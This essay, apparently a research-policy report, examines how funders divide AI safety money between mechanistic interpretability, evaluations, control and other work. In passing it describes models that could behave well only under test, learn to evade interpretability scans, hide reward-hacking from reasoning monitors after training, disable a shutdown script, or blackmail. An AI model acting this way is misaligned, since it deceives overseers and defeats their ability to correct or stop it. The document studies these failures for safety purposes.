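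Different people rated different areas, which is a more serious weakness in the ranking than its small numbers. The evaluation specialists who put evaluations near the top had not necessarily rated circuits. If researchers in one field are more optimistic about their own work than researchers in another, their field ranks higher without being any better. The survey was anonymous, and O'Brien and colleagues acknowledged that they couldn't check for this bias. Asking the same group to rate every area would have fixed this, but most of them would have been guessing about most of the list.

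With so few raters, one person's score can also change a ranking substantially. All three people who rated mechanistic understanding of reasoning gave it the maximum score for importance. If one of them had given it a 3, it would have dropped from 12th to 27th.

The scores also don't measure how much more good one programme would do than another. A rating of 4 for importance doesn't mean twice the harm prevented as a rating of 2, so a promise score of 17.5 isn't evidence of 1.6 times the benefit of a score of 10.9. The five-point scale also can't show that one area is a hundred times as important as another. O'Brien and colleagues didn't score neglectedness, but their tractability question partly covers it by asking about extra money. The survey therefore comes closer to measuring marginal returns than a poll about which problems matter most would.

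The ranking is most useful for deciding which questions to investigate. It gives a small funder some reason to look first at proposals to validate interpretability methods and to scrutinise a two-year, $10 million proposal for more circuit analysis. O'Brien and colleagues recommended putting grants below $10 million into independent evaluations of dangerous capabilities, tools for overseeing AI, and test environments with several interacting agents. The ranking is less informative for a funder with much more to spend.

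### How Open Philanthropy signalled its preferences

Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, expected to spend about $40 million over five months on its 2025 call for technical safety research, with more available if the applications were good enough. Grants would typically range from $50,000 to $5 million and could pay for anything from computing costs to a new organisation. The foundation described the call as partly an experiment to measure demand for funding. If a funder receives many more good proposals than it can pay for, it learns that the field could put more money to good use.

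The call covered 21 research areas. Staff starred the eight they most wanted to fund and marked three for which they would set a high bar. Model transparency, the group that included interpretability, had the most areas, but staff starred only one of its seven. They starred four of the five areas in adversarial machine learning, where one team tries to break another team's safeguards, including control evaluations.

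The starred area under "model transparency" was the use of methods based on model internals for realistic tasks, such as steering a model or finding inputs that make it misbehave. Applicants had to compare their method with the strongest available alternatives that didn't use internals. Open Philanthropy set a similar condition for research on probes, which it thought had not yet proved useful for realistic oversight. It also starred research that uses activations to estimate how often a model will do something very rare and very bad, but listed it under a different heading. Counting only the stars under "model transparency" therefore understates the foundation's interest in model internals.

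Within interpretability, the foundation considered how neglected an approach was. It wanted new ways of finding features beyond sparse autoencoders, which it called the most widely studied approach. Applicants had to name the limitation of existing methods that their project would address, and small changes that merely improved a familiar score were less likely to get funding. A proposal for a slightly better sparse autoencoder was therefore at a disadvantage even if the work was sound, because many researchers were already working on sparse autoencoders.

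The foundation said that its list leaned towards areas its grant evaluators knew, and it did not present those areas as objectively the most important. This bias has a benefit, since evaluators judge proposals more reliably in fields they understand. But a promising programme may get no money because nobody on the staff knows enough to recognise it, and outsiders could not distinguish this from a considered rejection.

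The call combined two aims that favour different research. One was to ensure the safety of AI agents with near-human ability, which suits methods that can be tested soon. The other was to find techniques that might still work on systems far more capable than people. Open Philanthropy thought the second aim would need fundamental research, and warned that such research often takes years or decades to become useful. It didn't publish a target for how much of the $40 million each aim should get, so readers can tell from the stars which research the staff preferred, but not how strongly.

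Open Philanthropy also ran separate calls for capability evaluations and for AI governance. Its criteria for governance proposals included cost-effectiveness, track record and theory of change (an account of how the work would reduce harm). Separate calls make it easier to find suitable reviewers but harder to apply the equal-return rule. If the evaluations budget runs out while good proposals remain, and the technical budget pays for weaker ones, reviewers on either call may not notice.

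### How the Alignment Project chose 60 grants

The Alignment Project, run by the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), covers many fields in a single competition. It received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, according to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. The institute shortlisted 101 and the project funded 60, less than 7.5% of the applications but 59% of the shortlist.

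Most of the selection therefore took place at the first stage, where applicants submitted a short expression of interest. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* allowed up to 500 words each for the problem and the planned results, and 200 for the budget. Assessors considered whether a proposal was relevant, feasible, innovative and likely to lead to practical use, and whether the team could deliver it. The published timetable left one week between the deadline and the shortlist. Shortlisted applicants then had about four weeks to improve their plans with help from an assigned research sponsor. A panel that excluded the sponsors then assessed the full proposals.

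A competition like this could in theory satisfy the equal-return rule without anyone estimating a curve. Reviewers would rank every proposal by expected harm prevented per pound, and the project would fund them in order until the money ran out. The weakest funded proposal in economics would be about as good as the weakest in interpretability, so moving money between the two fields would gain nothing. If interpretability researchers had already used up their best ideas, their proposals would fall below the cut-off and the field's share would shrink.

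The Alignment Project's review process is a reasonable way to choose between two similar proposals, but it gives much weaker grounds for thinking that the split of funding between fields is right. Its criteria include feasibility and innovation, but a feasible, innovative plan can still address a minor risk. Reviewers in cryptography and cognitive science may have different standards for a strong proposal. Each of the project's funders could also score applications by its own criteria, so a grant might reflect the priorities of one company or foundation more than a shared judgement of value.

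The choice of topics influenced that split before anyone applied. UK AISI concentrated on areas that it thought the AI safety community underrated. Its alignment team also hoped to turn gaps in alignment research into well-defined problems in established fields such as theoretical computer science, so that UK AISI could pay experts who weren't yet working on alignment to solve them. Recruiting these experts increases the number of safety researchers, whereas another grant in an established safety field may only move someone from one safety project to another.

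The research agenda nevertheless included interpretability. UK AISI's *Interpretability* describes examining and altering a model's internals as a way to detect deception and hidden abilities, and lists lie detection as a research problem. Some subjects in the agenda get more detail than others, but UK AISI's *Our priority research areas* says this should not be taken as a sign of importance, since much of the detail reflects what the institute's staff and collaborators had worked on. The three grants the institute highlighted were for an AI system designed to make its reasoning easier to inspect, economic research on rules and incentives for AI, and a more predictable training method. None is mechanistic interpretability in the usual sense, though three grants out of 60 are poor evidence about the whole set.

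UK AISI originally expected to open a second competition in the summer of 2026, which would have let it correct its choices in light of the first. *The Alignment Project* now says a similar programme is unlikely that year and that the institute will offer other academic grants instead.

### Leaving the comparison to someone else

Open Philanthropy published its staff's preferences between research areas for its technical call, and the AI Security Institute published criteria for judging proposals to the Alignment Project. Neither funder included an estimate of what an extra million would achieve in one programme compared with another. O'Brien and colleagues published a numerical comparison of research areas, but they were advising funders and had no grants to allocate.

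Some funders leave part of the decision to another organisation. Schmidt Sciences has issued its own call for AI safety research, SAFE-AI, which Open Philanthropy suggested to applicants as another source of money. It also helps fund the Alignment Project, where the use of its money depends partly on the institute's choice of topics and reviewers, and FAR.AI, whose managers decide much of the split. According to *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support*, FAR.AI planned to use its new funding to expand its research staff from 15 to more than 30, start a technical governance team, train at least 20 research fellows a year and run more events.

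An unrestricted grant to an organisation lets people close to the work move money quickly when a project disappoints, but it also makes the funder's priorities harder to trace. A foundation may support FAR.AI for its research on adversarial attacks and also end up paying for interpretability, or the reverse.

The Singapore Consensus, which researchers from several countries drew up in 2025, groups safety research into assessing risks, building trustworthy systems, and monitoring and intervening once systems are in use. O'Brien and colleagues noted that neither it nor the other surveys of the field ranked research directions. Leaving out a ranking may have made agreement easier, since nobody had to accept that their own subject came last. The list can help a funder notice a field it has overlooked, but it is little help in choosing between another $10 million for interpretability and another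 $10 million for AI control, because it includes both.

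## The case for large-scale funding

Advocates of a large increase in interpretability funding argue that testing a capable AI model's behaviour can't establish whether it is safe, because the model may behave well only during testing. They say researchers might find what this behaviour hides by looking inside the model. They also argue that more people and computing power could make such inspections reliable sooner, and that companies left to themselves will fund too little of this research or fund it too late.

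Most of the case for large-scale funding comes from three texts published in 2025. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote *The Urgency of Interpretability* for a general audience. Leo Gao's *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* defends the attempt to understand neural networks completely. The Federation of American Scientists' memo *Accelerating AI Interpretability To Promote U.S. Technological Leadership* makes proposals for the US government. None of the three names a sum of money.

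Their authors have interests in the subject. Anthropic sells AI models, employs a large interpretability team and invested in Goodfire. Amodei wrote that Anthropic would try to gain a commercial advantage from interpretability, especially in industries whose customers want decisions explained. Gao works on interpretability at OpenAI and was partly defending his own team's research, though he said he spoke only for himself. The memo's author, a fellow in a programme on AI safety policy, thanked Lee Sharkey and other interpretability researchers for their ideas. These interests are a reason for care with claims that outsiders can't check, such as how close Anthropic's researchers are to a breakthrough, though they don't make the arguments wrong.

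### Why good behaviour may prove little

Amodei argues that many of the risks of AI arise because nobody understands how the models work. Developers therefore can't reliably predict harmful behaviour or rule it out. Training might even produce a model that deceives people and seeks power. He compares testing such a model by its behaviour to asking someone whether they are a terrorist. The answers may be somewhat useful, but a terrorist has every reason to lie. Barez and colleagues likewise consider safety training and red-teaming unreliable against a model that only pretends to share its developers' aims.

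Passing a safety test can be weak evidence that a model is safe. Suppose one model in ten hides a dangerous tendency. If the tests catch half of the dangerous models and pass every safe one, a pass lowers the probability that a model is dangerous from 10% to about 5%. If the dangerous models recognise every test and behave well during it, the probability stays at 10%, no matter how many tests the developers run.

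Perfect concealment would be difficult, though, because a model would have to recognise even the tests that look like ordinary work and never slip up in real use. In April 2025 Amodei wrote that nobody had solid evidence of deception and power-seeking in real-world situations, although researchers had produced lying models with somewhat artificial training. He thought this evidence was lacking partly because nobody understood models well enough to catch one thinking deceitful thoughts.

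This reply makes the worry hard to refute, because bad behaviour counts as evidence of danger and good behaviour as possible concealment. Amodei saw the problem, and said he could sympathise both with people who find the theoretical arguments for deception compelling and with those who find them laughable. He thought interpretability was the most likely source of "smoking gun" evidence. On this view, even someone who doubts that models deceive people has a reason to fund the research, because it could show whether they do.

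The case for concealment is strongest for models that can tell a test from real use, and the results for Claude Sonnet 4.5 suggest that some already can.

### What researchers might find inside

Amodei hopes that developers will eventually be able to give a model a "brain scan" that would probably find any tendency to lie or seek power, along with weaknesses to jailbreaks. They would scan the model, retrain it and scan it again to see whether the retraining had worked. Today developers discover a jailbreak only when someone finds a prompt that works. If they could see what dangerous knowledge a model has, they might be able to block jailbreaks systematically. The Federation of American Scientists adds that interpretability could help developers correct outdated facts in a model or make it forget secrets it has memorised. Existing methods for both often damage the model's other abilities.

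A scan could be useful without being very reliable. Suppose again that one model in ten is dangerous and that the dangerous ones pass every behavioural test. If a scan catches 70% of the dangerous models and wrongly flags 5% of the safe ones, a model that passes the scan has a 3.4% chance of being dangerous instead of 10%. The 70% figure is hard to establish, because researchers can measure a scan's success only on models whose flaws they already know about, usually because they planted the flaws themselves.

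In an experiment at Anthropic, one team deliberately gave a model a flaw, and other teams tried to work out what was wrong with it. Several succeeded, and some of those made good use of interpretability tools. This is evidence that the tools can help, though it doesn't show whether cheaper methods would have done as well.

Gao compares understanding a model's mechanisms to using a debugger. A programmer can look for a fault by printing a few values, then guessing what to print next. A debugger lets the programmer pause the program and inspect its state, which often exposes several wrong assumptions at once. Understanding a model's mechanisms could help researchers choose between explanations that predict the same behaviour, such as that the model is honest or that it is waiting for a chance to cheat. It could also show why a safety method works, and so whether it is likely to keep working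 on very different future systems.

Current tools are far from showing researchers everything in a model. Anthropic found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, but Amodei believes that even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts. If so, Anthropic had found at most 3% of them. Barez and colleagues doubt that today's methods are good enough to catch the most serious failures that behavioural tests miss.

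A model could also learn to evade the scan. Training it until the scan looks clean may only teach it to represent deceit in a form the scan doesn't detect. Amodei therefore wants developers to treat the scan like a hidden exam. He recommends that they not train directly on its results and seldom use it to guide changes during a single training run, because each change leaks a little information about the exam into the model. This precaution would make the scan more trustworthy but less useful for repairs. A commenter who defended Gao's essay expected deeper understanding to work better, since developers could correct the cause of a problem and the model might find it harder to evade them. That is plausible, but nobody has yet built the methods it would require.

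### Would more people and computing power help?

Gao's best evidence of progress is that researchers can now explain a behaviour with a much smaller circuit. In 2022, a team studied how a language model completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to". The circuit the team found left out a large part of the network but still had more than two dozen attention heads with 64 channels each, over 1,500 channels in all. By 2025, Gao's team could explain behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about six channels and neurons.

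His team also used a slightly stricter test. The researchers replaced the activity of everything outside the circuit with its average over ordinary training text and checked that the model could still do the task. The 2022 team had averaged over sentences of the kind it was studying, and those averages can supply information that the circuit is supposed to explain, such as the fact that the next word is a name.

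The comparison is somewhat biased toward the newer method, because Gao's team trained new models to be easy to interpret, while the 2022 team studied an existing one. Gao acknowledges this and guesses that researchers could extend the technique to existing models. He also hopes to work upwards from small systems, since researchers who fully explained GPT-1, OpenAI's first GPT model, would learn a lot about how to explain GPT-2.

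Gao reports that every existing technique scores zero on the field's strictest measures of understanding. He finds this somewhat encouraging, because researchers have a clear way to measure progress and plenty of room to improve. A sceptic could take the same score as a sign that the goal is far away. The score alone doesn't show whether another $100 million would raise it.

One commenter on Gao's essay thought that nobody could ever reach full understanding. A model absorbs more detail about the world than any person could hold in mind. Asking one question at a time doesn't solve this, since being certain of the answer would require ruling out hidden structure anywhere else in the network that might overturn it. Even approximate answers are difficult to get. When a researcher switches off one component, others sometimes compensate, so the experiment understates what the first component was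 doing. The commenter added that if ambitious researchers settle for approximate answers, it is unclear how their programme differs from pragmatic interpretability.

Gao concedes that full understanding "might not even be possible" but thinks the payoff is large enough to justify the bet. The commenter who defended his essay set a lower bar, calling a line of research promising if it could lead somewhere after ten years of effort, perhaps with a lot of help from AI, even if its results look very limited now. The critic still wanted most of the ambitious projects to continue, because they might give researchers new abilities and remain useful for very different AI systems. The two disagreed more about what the research can be expected to achieve than about whether anyone should fund it.

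It is less clear how much faster the work would go with more money. Amodei and Gao both describe many open directions, such as tracing circuits in large commercial models, breaking a network's parameters into simpler parts and developing mathematical theories of how networks learn. Different teams can pursue these in parallel. Amodei adds that much of the work doesn't need huge computing resources, so universities can do it. These are decent reasons to think the field could use more people, but neither he nor Gao compares past results with past spending. Amodei thinks speed matters because he expected reliable scans to take five to ten years and feared that very powerful AI would arrive first.

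Gao also says that few researchers bother to meet a stricter standard of proof, because the resulting circuit may look no more impressive than older ones. If funders gave more money on the same terms, they might get more circuits with weak evidence. They could instead pay for rigour directly, for example by rewarding teams that raise scores on the strictest measures.

### Why companies might pay too little

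Companies have less reason to fund research when other people get most of the benefit. Suppose a study would cost $10 million and produce $30 million of benefits, but the company that pays for it would gain only $6 million because rivals could read the published results. The company would turn the study down, even though society would gain a net $20 million. A government or foundation that counted everyone's benefits would fund it.

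Advocates who regard interpretability as basic science take this argument further. They think it will have many later uses, some of which nobody can predict. Amodei gives examples of foreseeable uses. Lenders could use AI for mortgage decisions, which the law requires them to explain. Biologists could learn from the patterns that models find in DNA and proteins. Neuroscientists could test ideas on artificial networks, which are much easier to record from than brains. Interpretability might even help people judge whether an AI system has experiences that matter morally, since developers could accidentally train a model to claim that it is fine when it isn't.

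Sparse autoencoders, which help people look for concepts inside chatbots, are themselves an unforeseen benefit of earlier research. Barez and colleagues trace them to work on sparse coding in the 1990s, including a 1996 study by Bruno Olshausen and David Field that modelled vision.

The example also shows why basic science is an uncertain justification for urgent spending. Nearly three decades passed between the 1996 study and the use of SAEs on large language models, and a funder worried about the AI systems of the next few years can't rely on benefits that take so long. People also remember the basic research that proved useful and forget much of the research that didn't. The case for basic science applies to mathematical theories of learning and cell biology too, so advocates who want a larger share of a safety budget for interpretability need to argue more specifically that research on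 models' internals would reveal dangers that other methods miss. Amodei's examples from biology suggest that some unplanned uses can arrive much sooner, but these are scientific and commercial returns and may do nothing for safety.

Amodei's own plans are an obvious objection to the claim that companies will spend too little. He urged competitors to invest more if they didn't want Anthropic to have an advantage, and competition of this kind is how a market would be expected to supply the research. Advocates reply that companies will favour work that pays quickly. *AI Forge* (2026), the US defence research agency DARPA's guide to its new programme, makes this argument about military uses. It argues that industry neglects problems such as certifying AI for life-or-death decisions because they have no immediate commercial payoff. How much grants would add to what companies already do is a separate,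 largely empirical question.

### The federation's three proposals

The Federation of American Scientists wants the US government to act as a funder, a research partner and a customer.

- **Research investment.** The government would name interpretability a strategic priority in its national plan for AI research. The White House budget office could then tell agencies to follow the plan in their budget requests, and Congress would vote the money. Agencies could spend it on grants and prizes, or promise in advance to buy tools that meet a set standard. Companies could get tax credits for doing the research or for adopting interpretable AI.
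- **Research agreements.** Agencies would work with AI companies and interpretability organisations to attack AI systems meant for high-stakes use. The partners would then use interpretability tools to repair the weaknesses they found.
- **Preference in procurement.** Agencies that buy advanced AI for high-stakes work would favour systems that people can understand better. They could do this by treating poor understanding of a system as part of its cost.

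The federation admits that the procurement preference would be hard to apply, because there is no accepted way to rank AI systems by how interpretable they are. A poor ranking could reward companies for convincing explanations that don't match what their models do. The federation suggests developing standard measures first, though it thinks even this may be premature.

Amodei wanted governments to make AI companies disclose their safety practices, including how they use interpretability to test models before release, but he thought it was too early to require any particular test. He also wanted limits on chip exports to China, so that democratic countries could gain a lead of a year or two in AI and use part of it for interpretability. Those limits would also hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors.

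The federation argues that the possible reward justifies the investment, but it gives no estimate of costs and benefits. It acknowledges that research can fail and that a good safety strategy also needs evaluations and control measures. A hypothetical example shows why advocates may see little need for an estimate. Suppose a programme costs $100 million a year for five years, and the catastrophe it might prevent would kill a million people. If each life is worth $10 million, the harm is $10 trillion, and the programme breaks even if it lowers the chance of the catastrophe by just 1 in 20,000.

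That is a persuasive reason to spend more on AI safety, but it gives funders little reason to choose interpretability over other approaches. Supporters of evaluations or AI control could claim the same reduction of 1 in 20,000, and it would be hard to prove them wrong. If $500 million spent on control would lower the chance by 1 in 5,000, a funder who chose interpretability would give up three quarters of the possible benefit. The case for a large increase therefore needs a comparison with other safety research, which none of the three texts offers.

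### What the US government has adopted

The US government has adopted part of the federation's first proposal. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for a programme on interpretability, AI control and robustness, led by DARPA with the National Science Foundation and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. According to the American Institute of Physics, the plan also named these subjects as priorities for a future national research plan. That September, the White House (2025) listed interpretability as an area of emphasis in its guidance to agencies on research budgets. This resembles the route the federation had described, but the federation's memo may not have been the cause, since official bodies had made similar recommendations in 2019 and 2021.

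DARPA launched its AI Forge programme in June 2026, after a workshop with eight leading AI companies and officials from more than fifteen defence and intelligence agencies. Universities will lead the projects, and DARPA's *AI Forge Program* (2026) lists funding of $750,000 to $3 million or more per project, for up to a year. DARPA expects researchers to share their results under open-source licences, so they should spread easily.

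Some of the research won't be mechanistic interpretability. The five challenges DARPA lists under "interpretability" include finding the causes of a model's behaviour inside it and tracing the decisions of AI agents, but also explaining failures without access to the model's internals and working out how to judge scientific work done by AI.

Researchers had not yet received any money by late summer. On 26 August 2026, GovSignals' *About AI Forge*, a page on the programme's official platform, listed 129 participating institutions and no active projects. The Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026) found that most of the plan's 103 recommendations had progressed by 27 August, but a recommendation can progress well before any research begins.

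The Federation of American Scientists' other proposals have had less success. AI Forge brings companies, universities and agencies together, which partly matches the federation's proposal for research agreements, but only US universities and military academies can lead projects. AI Forge also offers no tax credits or purchase commitments. The federation was still arguing for a procurement preference after the Action Plan came out.

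AI Forge seems small compared with the funding increase that advocates want. GovSignals reports a first-round budget cap of $1.5 million per project, excluding computing, and DARPA expects to make several awards a year. If DARPA makes eight awards a year at the cap and a third go to interpretability, the field will get about $4 million a year, roughly 4% of a reasonable guess at its current annual spending.

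## The case for funding practical interpretability as one tool among several

Some researchers would fund interpretability tools when they help with a particular safety problem, alongside other safeguards. They want neither a large increase in interpretability funding nor a large cut. Neel Nanda and his team at Google DeepMind have made the fullest case for this position, which they reached after years of pursuing a more ambitious goal.

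### How Nanda changed his mind

Nanda said on the AI safety podcast AXRP (2023) that he wanted to reverse-engineer neural networks and held himself to an "extremely high standard" of understanding a system's internal thinking. By July 2025 he no longer saw a way to meet that standard before competition pushed companies into releasing AI at least as capable as people. Robert Wiblin, who interviewed him for the 80,000 Hours podcast, summed up the change as a move from "low chance of incredibly big deal" to "high chance of medium big deal".

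Modest and ambitious interpretability projects can have the same expected value. Nanda wasn't sure that interpretability had become much less valuable on average, because he had grown more optimistic about modest projects as he lost faith in ambitious ones. Modest projects also have a practical advantage for funders, who will probably be able to tell sooner whether they are working.

Google DeepMind's team has doubts about full understanding because of technical problems that persist after years of work. Sparse autoencoders still fail to capture part of a model's activity, and larger ones keep revealing concepts that smaller ones missed. Models have also become harder to trace, since many now write long reasoning, use other software and choose their words partly at random. The team suspects that a network contains some clear structure, which researchers have learned to find, and a long tail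 of messy rules, on which they have made little progress.

This makes it very hard to show that a model isn't deceptive. As Wiblin put it to Nanda, researchers might understand 90% of a model and the deception could be in the other 10%. Nanda thinks nobody should expect certainty from any field of safety research, but that a moderately reliable way to detect deceptive AI would still be very helpful.

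He gave an example of how a good result can mislead. David Bau's group altered a language model to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, and when asked how to get to the tower, the model gave train directions to Rome. Later work suggested that the old fact was still there and the new one was drowning it out, though it had seemed to replace it. If a user mentioned the tower and then asked where Barack Obama was born, the altered model could answer "Rome". The difference between removing a fact and suppressing it matters to a company that wants to release a model with no knowledge of biological weapons, because anyone with a full copy can undo this kind of suppression fairly easily.

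A practical programme also suits a company that sells AI products. The team denies that it changed its research direction to prove itself useful to Google, and points out that several researchers outside AI companies had already argued for a similar approach.

### Why a detector with different errors is valuable

An unreliable detector can be worth buying if it fails on different cases from the detectors a company already has. If a monitor that reads a model's written reasoning and a probe each miss 20% of dangerous cases, together they miss 4% (0.2 × 0.2) when their errors are independent and 20% when they miss the same cases. If the correlation between their misses is ρ, together they miss 0.04 + 0.16ρ of the cases, which is 12% when ρ is 0.5. Before adding a probe, a company therefore needs to know what share of the monitor's misses the probe would catch.

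The benefit also depends on how the company combines the two detectors. In the table, each detector wrongly flags 5% of safe cases, independently of the other.

| Arrangement | Dangerous cases missed if misses are independent | Dangerous cases missed if misses coincide | Safe cases flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| One detector | 20% | 20% | 5% |
| Alarm if either fires | 4% | 20% | 9.75% |
| Alarm only if both fire | 36% | 20% | 0.25% |

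Because probes are so cheap to run, Nanda has suggested using them as a first filter and running a costlier check, such as a second language model reading the reasoning, only when the probe fires. This arrangement, shown in the last row, saves money and avoids most false alarms, but with these detectors it would miss more dangerous cases than either one alone. A company that filters this way needs to make the probe much more sensitive and use the costlier check to rule out the extra false alarms.

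Nanda's reasons for expecting the errors to differ are plausible, but they aren't measurements. He said that if he were planning an escape from a locked room, he would find it much harder to fool a good brain scan than someone reading his notebook. A model also gets little feedback on whether it has evaded a probe, and a probe can examine the early stages of the model's computation, before the model has had much chance to detect the monitoring.

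Training can remove this advantage. Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI studied models that cheated on programming tasks and admitted it in their written reasoning. When the researchers trained the reasoning to look good, the models often kept cheating but stopped mentioning it. Nanda warned that training a model against a deception probe could backfire in the same way. The errors could also coincide if developers build both detectors from the same set of planted lies, because both may miss a kind of lie that nobody thought to plant.

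### Start with the problem and try the simplest tool

In December 2025 Google DeepMind's team published a method for choosing and running projects. Researchers start from a safety problem, such as models that behave better when they know someone is testing them. They can't experiment on future models, so they choose a *proxy task* that they can measure on a current model. Success on the task should make them more confident that they are making progress on the real problem. They first try the simplest methods, such as changing the prompt, reading the model's written reasoning or fitting a probe, and develop something more elaborate only if these fail.

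*Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) supports this approach with tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 in which simple steering worked better than more complex methods.

In the team's study of shutdown resistance, the simplest tools were enough. While a model was working through maths problems, the researchers warned it that its computer would shut down before it could finish. The model could prevent this by disabling a script, and it sometimes did so even when they asked it to allow the shutdown. This looked like the self-preservation that many people fear in advanced AI.

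The team read the reasoning of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and concluded that the model was confused about which instruction took priority. When the researchers told it that shutdown came before the maths, it always complied. They ended the project there, without using any tool for examining a model's internals. Nanda called this "slightly embarrassing" for the field's more sophisticated techniques. The explanation may not hold for every model, since the research group Palisade later found that some of OpenAI's Codex models still occasionally resisted shutdown after the clearer instruction.

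Other problems do call for internal tools. In a project that the team supervised, researchers wanted to stop a model from learning a misleading cue that appeared in every training example, without changing the examples. Several methods failed, and only removing the model's internal activity corresponding to the unwanted concept worked. This method could, for instance, prevent emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow kind of bad behaviour starts to behave badly in general.

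Researchers can also start from curiosity, but the team wants them to set a deadline, and its own target is two weeks. By then they should have found a task on which their idea makes a difference, or at least a prediction they can test without relying on interpretability's own concepts. For example, showing that adding a pattern makes a model blackmail people more often is better evidence than finding a feature that merely seems to represent tests. A researcher who has found neither by the deadline can extend it once and should then try something else.

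Proxy tasks can mislead as well. A lie detector that responds only when a model writes "I should lie now" could score perfectly on a poor test and still miss a model that lies without writing this. The auditing game in which Anthropic's researchers planted a flaw in a model for teams to find had a similar weakness. The teams had a set of training documents, a small fraction of which were obviously suspicious, so some of the solutions amounted to an elaborate text search. The same approach might fail on a flaw that nobody had planted.

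### Paying for solved problems

The team's advice suggests that funders should pay for progress on a problem and leave the choice of technique open, although it was written for researchers and doesn't cover how to divide a budget. A conventional grant might provide $2 million for better sparse autoencoders. A funder could instead offer that money for finding out whether a model is hiding an ability, and let the researchers use prompts, probes, autoencoders or anything else that worked. Open Philanthropy's 2025 call for proposals partly took this approach by requiring applicants to compare their methods with the best alternatives that didn't use a model's internals.

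A funder who pays this way gives up control over how much of the money goes to interpretability. In the shutdown study, almost none of it would have gone to examining the model's internals. The team doesn't mind, because it thinks interpretability researchers have useful skills beyond their tools, such as testing rival explanations of strange behaviour. But this way of funding makes the return on mechanistic interpretability harder to calculate. If the salaries count as interpretability spending, a funder may be tempted to count every problem these researchers solve as an interpretability success, even those they solved by reading the model's answers.

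Paying only for solved problems would also neglect work that helps other researchers, such as data sets and shared software, which the team wants to see more of. And it could draw researchers towards problems that are easy to score. A funder can reduce both risks by paying for some tools in advance and changing the test problems regularly.

Nanda told Wiblin that interpretability probably already attracts too large a share of the people entering AI safety, partly because its puzzles are appealing and partly because it has better teaching materials than newer fields such as AI control. He would still like interpretability to grow, because he thinks far more AI researchers should work on safety of every kind. He also doubts that people can move between fields as easily as money can, and expects he would be much less effective in another field.

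In their 2026 survey, Barez and colleagues likewise treat interpretability as one part of a wider set of defences. They warn that spending too much on it could leave AI systems less safe if behavioural safeguards or safety training would have reduced the risk more. They recommend spreading investment across interpretability, behavioural evaluation, training methods, monitoring, technical governance and the software that surrounds a model. They also say that before making a large investment in interpretability, a funder should estimate how much it would improve safety compared with other uses of the same resources.

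This advice is somewhat more credible because many of the people giving it do interpretability research themselves. But it gives funders little guidance on how much of their budget should go to interpretability. A funder could spread money across all six areas and give interpretability either 5% or 50%, and the survey doesn't include the estimate it recommends.

One of the survey's reasons for caution is the cost of computing. Training a cross-layer transcoder, a more complex relative of the sparse autoencoder, on a model with nine billion parameters can take thousands of GPU-hours (hours of work by one specialised chip). At an assumed price of $3 an hour, 5,000 GPU-hours would cost $15,000, much less than a researcher's salary. Cost is a stronger objection for the largest commercial models, for which Barez and colleagues consider the method impractical.

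For monitoring tools, a funder could make a rough version of the recommended estimate. Suppose a company's existing monitor misses 20% of the dangerous cases in a test. Adding a new probe would reduce that to 10%, while spending the same money on improving the monitor would reduce it to 15%. The probe is the better purchase, even if it is the less accurate detector on its own. The estimate is only as good as the test cases, and it doesn't help with basic research whose uses nobody can yet specify.

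### Would short-term tasks starve the science?

Advocates of ambitious interpretability worry that funders who demand progress on near-term tasks will neglect the science that later tools depend on. Leo Gao published *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* four days after the Google DeepMind statement, partly to argue that the ambitious approach was still making progress. A commenter on the statement thought it nearly impossible to predict how the most important discoveries will be useful. As an example, the commenter asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin trying to predict how their theories would change the world before inventing them, and considering only plans that would produce results within ten years.

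*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* objects to judging tools such as probes and steering by their effect on a chosen measure, but acknowledges that it is hard to win support for slow, speculative research with unspecified benefits when powerful AI may arrive soon.

Google DeepMind's team concedes that curiosity-driven research may produce the biggest breakthroughs and that some of the field should do it, though its members disagree about how much. They think this research already attracts more people than its value justifies, so the next researcher should probably do something more practical. They find it hard to tell whether reverse engineering in particular has too many people. They describe the two-week deadline as a time to decide whether to continue, and accept longer deadlines for slow work such as designing new kinds of network.

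The team would let ambitious researchers use methods as complex as they like but would judge them by results on practical tasks. The two sides disagree most about this standard. A theory could be correct and important for years before it improved any safety measure, and the standard would make it look like a failure in the meantime. But without such a standard, researchers can spend years improving a score that means little, and the team came to see much of its own work on sparse autoencoders this way.

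The history of the tools gives both sides some support. Researchers were using probes before the term "mechanistic interpretability" existed, so one of the most practical tools didn't depend on attempts at full reverse engineering. But the Sonnet 4.5 result, a leading example in the case for pragmatism, came from fairly open-ended research. Jack Lindsey's five-person team at Anthropic began by wondering what would happen if they steered the model towards treating its situation as real use.

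Lindsey finds measurable tasks useful for checking a result at the end, but is wary of focusing on them too much. Another project he supervised ran for a month or two without a clear goal. The researchers found a pattern linked to the model's usual "assistant" character, and only then asked whether strengthening it would protect against jailbreaks.

Google DeepMind's team attributes this success to good judgement and to early access to new models, in which a curious researcher is likely to find something interesting. Most academics lack that access, so the case for strict deadlines is stronger for them. A funder could reasonably judge most grants by progress on a safety problem and reserve a smaller amount for longer exploration by researchers with good track records. Neither the team nor its critics say how large that reserve should be.

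## The case for moving money to other safety work

Other critics would move much of the money for mechanistic interpretability to different safety work. They argue that other methods can already do most of what interpretability promises, or that understanding a model does little good unless somebody acts on it. Their suggestions for where the money should go range from a different way of studying models' internals to lobbying for new laws.

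### Segerie's objections to each route

Charbel-Raphaël Segerie (2023) gave the first full statement of the sceptical case in *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*. He started from Neel Nanda's list of 20 ways interpretability might reduce the risk from AI, and disagreed with most of them. He argued more generally that other methods could probably achieve the same goals better.

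One argument for interpretability was that studying today's models would help researchers predict future ones. For example, the induction circuit appears suddenly during training, which suggests that models can gain abilities abruptly. Segerie pointed out that researchers could see this jump from behaviour alone. They asked a model to copy random sequences at intervals during training, and at some point it began to succeed. Looking inside the model showed only which components appeared at the same time. He thought anyone who wanted to predict future systems should read new conference papers and watch what people were building.

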